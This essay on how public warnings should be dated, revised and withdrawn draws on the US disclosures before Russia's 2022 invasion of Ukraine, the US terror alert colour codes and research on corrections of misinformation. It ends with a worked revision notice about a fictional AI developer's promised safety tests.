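The US disclosures did more to undermine Russia's excuses for invading Ukraine than to prevent the invasion. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was calling out Russia's plans in order to remove any reason it might give for invading. When Russian media reported Ukrainian attacks and a planned offensive, Western audiences had already heard that Moscow would stage such incidents. Russia invaded, but it convinced few Western governments that it was acting in self-defence.

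The early warnings helped to prepare sanctions and gave Britain and the United States time to send Ukraine weapons, including the anti-tank missiles that Britain supplied in January. Burns said allied leaders had told him that the credibility of American intelligence helped hold the alliance together. But Gustafson and colleagues found that the American assessments had no immediate effect on doubtful allies. Much of that credibility therefore came from the invasion, which proved the warnings right.

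That success made it tempting to publish weaker intelligence. After the invasion, an American official said that published intelligence did not have to be "solid" because getting ahead of Putin mattered more. Gustafson and colleagues warn that releasing such intelligence could waste the trust that earlier releases had earned.

### The mistake that the revisions missed

American analysts were right that Putin intended to invade Ukraine, but they misjudged his army and thought Kyiv could easily fall. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Before the war, officials told journalists that an invasion might kill 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russia's losses at 300,000, including 120,000 dead, in a war that had lasted far longer than they had expected.

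The public revisions did not catch analysts' underestimate of Ukraine's chances because they only covered whether and when Putin would attack. Analysts can count tanks and artillery, but they cannot properly judge training, morale and command until an army fights. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that the sudden collapse of Afghanistan's government in 2021 may also have made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about Ukraine. General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight.

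US officials overestimated Russia's military strength, but this did not spoil their forecast of an invasion, because Russia's leaders overestimated it too. In October 2021 the officials judged that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. An actor's intentions depend on how strong it believes it is, so this belief mattered to the forecast even though it was wrong. The French had a better idea of how much the war would hurt Russia, and this led them to a worse forecast of whether Putin would start it.

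The overestimate of Russia's military capability still had consequences. American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky, and critics argue that Ukraine's allies could have sent more weapons earlier if they had expected it to hold out. When an actor does what the issuer predicted, readers tend to trust the rest of the warning too, including parts that nobody has tested, so the issuer should review its claims about capability and intention separately.

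### A procedure for changing a warning

A group that issues warnings can avoid most of these problems by following a few rules from the start.

1. Say in the first version what would raise or lower the estimate, and choose facts that outsiders can check.
2. Number and date every version, give the date of the main evidence, and keep the old versions online.
3. In each new version, give the old estimate, the new one, and the fact that made the difference.
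4. Say whether the evidence changed or only the wording.
5. Give every warning an expiry date. On that date, renew it, revise it or withdraw it.

The first rule matters most, because people who have accused someone in public tend to find reasons to keep believing the accusation. A group that has already written "we would lower our estimate if Larkmoor hired an outside tester" will find it harder to dismiss the tester if Larkmoor hires one. Someone who did not write the warning should decide whether that condition has been met.

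Under the fourth rule, the White House could have worded its 2 February correction this way: "We are dropping the word 'imminent' because it suggested that Putin had decided to invade. Our evidence has not changed. Russia could attack within days of an order, but we have not seen an order."

A group should not publish a new version whenever its estimate moves by a point or two, because readers would soon start ignoring the updates. It can wait for the next scheduled review unless the estimate moves into a different band of its likelihood scale or one of the listed facts appears. If the change means people need to act differently, the group should publish at once.

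An expiry date should match the claim. A warning that Larkmoor will start training before the end of March should expire on 31 March, while a judgment about a government's long-term aims might last six months. The issuer should explain that it no longer vouches for an expired warning, but that the danger may remain. For example, the American embassy's 48-hour warning in Moscow in 2024 expired about two weeks before the concert hall attack.

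A group that withdraws a claim has to tell everyone who relied on it. In September 2002 a source told Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, that Iraq was speeding up its production of chemical and biological weapons. The Chilcot inquiry found that MI6 had concluded by mid-February 2003 that the source was lying, but did not tell the prime minister's office. Britain joined the invasion in March, and MI6 formally withdrew the reports in July. Knowing in February that the source was lying might not have changed ministers' decision, just as the news that Germany had no atomic bomb did not stop the Manhattan Project. But it would have let them reconsider the evidence.

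### Colour codes and dated bulletins

A warning with no expiry date can stay in force for years, as the US government's terrorism alerts did. In March 2002 the Bush administration introduced a scale of five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe risk. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised the whole country to orange five times by January 2004. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Domestic flights went to orange at the same time and stayed there until the system ended in 2011.

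People could not tell from a colour what the threat was or what to do about it. Yet in 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security during an orange alert. The lack of stated reasons also invited suspicion. In August 2004, three months before a presidential election, the government raised the level for financial buildings in New York, New Jersey and Washington. Officials admitted days later that much of the intelligence was at least three years old. The government should have said so at the start, even though old intelligence can still point to a live plot. Tom Ridge, then the homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed him to raise the national level just before the election and that he had wondered whether politics was involved.

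In 2009 a review panel reported that the public was at best indifferent to the US Homeland Security Advisory System and at worst had lost confidence in it. The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced it in April 2011.

| Feature | Colour codes, 2002 to 2011 | Advisory system, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | A colour, sometimes with a short explanation | A written description of the threat and advice on what to do |
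| When it ends | When officials choose another colour | On a printed date, unless officials extend it |
| Normal state | Yellow | No alert in force |
| Test for the highest level | General factors that officials weighed | "Imminent" means a credible, specific and impending threat |

The new system defined "imminent" in advance, which the White House did not do in January 2022. But its criteria for an alert were so strict that the Department of Homeland Security issued none for more than four years. In December 2015 the department added a milder notice, the bulletin, which describes general trends and usually expires within about six months.

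Some bulletins were set to expire much sooner. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the department warned of possible Iranian retaliation in a bulletin due to expire after two weeks. The short period made sense because officials expected to understand the danger better soon.

A warning with an expiry date can still be renewed repeatedly. From January 2021 to November 2023 the department kept bulletins in force almost continuously, and all of them described a heightened threat in similar terms, so readers of the fifth or sixth could not easily tell what was new. The expiry dates did make officials decide every few months whether to renew the warning, and in November 2023 they let the last bulletin in the series lapse. Under the colour codes nobody had to make that decision, so airports could stay on orange for almost five years. A group that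 renews a warning should therefore give a fresh reason, even if the reason is only that it looked for new evidence and found none.

### Why people go on using retracted claims

Readers may rely on a claim after its issuer has withdrawn it. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. When asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke, many people still mentioned the paint or gas, although most of them remembered the correction.

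The correction had removed the only explanation for the fire without replacing it. Readers relied less on the paint and gas when Johnson and Seifert gave them another cause, evidence of arson. If a watchdog group learns that Larkmoor cancelled its testing contract for some reason other than avoiding a bad result, it should therefore state that reason. "The tester closed its business in December" will work better than "we no longer believe that Larkmoor was hiding something."

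*The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (Ecker et al., 2022) reviews the later research and gives two likely reasons why false claims still influence people after being corrected. People may fail to fit the correction into their understanding of the event, or they may remember the false claim without the correction. Ecker and colleagues recommend explaining why the claim was wrong and giving the true account. They also found that corrections rarely strengthen the false belief, so an issuer can repeat a claim when withdrawing it.

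Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with about 6,500 participants and found that, on average, a correction removed most but not quite all of a false claim's influence. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. A group that issued a false warning should therefore withdraw it itself, and quickly. A respected group has to work harder to correct its warning, because more people will have believed it.

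Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern when they asked Americans, Australians and Germans about reports from the first weeks of the Iraq war, some of which the media had since retracted. Americans tended to go on believing retracted reports even when they knew about the retraction. Germans and Australians discounted them, and the researchers attributed the difference to those two groups' greater suspicion of the official reasons for the war. Suspicion helped in this case, but it may also lead readers to reject a true warning.

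A correction may also fail to repair the harm to the accused. Emily Thorson (2016) gave people a false and damaging claim about an invented politician and immediately corrected it. They accepted the correction but still liked him less than people who had never read the claim. Larkmoor's customers might react the same way, so a group cannot assume that a later apology will undo the harm of a false alarm.

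### Does changing an assessment cost trust?

An issuer may fear that readers will see a revision as an admission of incompetence. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this with projections about Covid-19 in *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (2020), which reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise support for scientists at first, but the gain shrank when people learned that the projection had changed, and in some cases trust fell. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) found much the same with 328 British adults, who read either a confident announcement about a vaccine or one that admitted uncertainty, and then learned that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government.

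These results suggest that much of the damage comes from false certainty in the first version. The White House may have avoided this on 11 February 2022, when Sullivan said he did not know whether Putin had decided to invade Ukraine. Biden could therefore say a week later that Putin had decided, without contradicting the earlier assessment.

Two studies of weather forecasts had different results on whether changing a forecast lowers trust, but both suggest that an issuer should not keep an outdated estimate in order to look consistent. In the first, Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn (2020) showed people a series of snowfall forecasts and asked them to decide whether to close schools. Forecasts that changed lowered trust, but inaccurate forecasts lowered it more. In their second study, published in 2023, changes unexpectedly raised trust, perhaps because they alerted people to the uncertainty.

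Giving a reason also helps. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) asked Americans to judge an imaginary president who threatened to use force and then backed down. People disapproved much less if he said that new information had changed his mind. A president might say this even if it were false, so a reader should look for the information itself.

Readers can also read too much into a revision. Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen (2015) found that when a forecaster raises or lowers a probability, people expect the next change to go in the same direction. If a group lowers its estimate from 65 to 40 percent, some readers will assume that the estimate will keep falling toward zero. The group should say so if it expects no further change.

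None of these studies involved an accusation, and an accused company may present any revision as proof that the whole warning was false. The group will probably still lose less credibility by publishing the change itself than by letting the company reveal it.

### A revision notice

In the first section, a watchdog group warned that the fictional developer Larkmoor was likely to start training a new model without the outside tests it had promised. Suppose the group published this warning on 12 January and Larkmoor then hired a tester. The group could publish the following notice.

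> Version 2 (20 February) replaces version 1 (12 January). We now think Larkmoor is unlikely (20 to 45 percent) to start training its new model before the end of March without outside safety tests. In January we said this was likely (55 to 80 percent). Larkmoor has since shown us a signed contract with an outside tester, which we had said would lower our estimate. It signed after our warning, so we cannot tell what it intended in January. Our confidence is moderate because the contract lets Larkmoor postpone the tests, and we would raise our estimate if it did. Hospitals should still update old software. This notice expires on 31 March.

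Suppose the group's exact estimate in January was a 65 percent chance that Larkmoor meant to skip the tests. The group puts the chance of seeing such a contract at 60 percent if Larkmoor now means to hold the tests, and 10 percent if it still means to skip them. The odds that it means to skip them then fall from 65:35 to about 11:35, a probability of about 24 percent. If the contract had no clause allowing a delay, a company that meant to skip the tests would be less likely to sign it. If that chance were 2 percent instead of 10, the estimate would fall to about 6 percent, and the group could reasonably withdraw the warning.

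The group should send the notice to the regulator, the hospitals and every reporter who covered the first version, and put it at the top of the original page. If the group had learned instead that one of its contractors had invented his account, the notice would be a correction, and the group would have to say which claims had depended on him and whether the remaining evidence still supported a warning.
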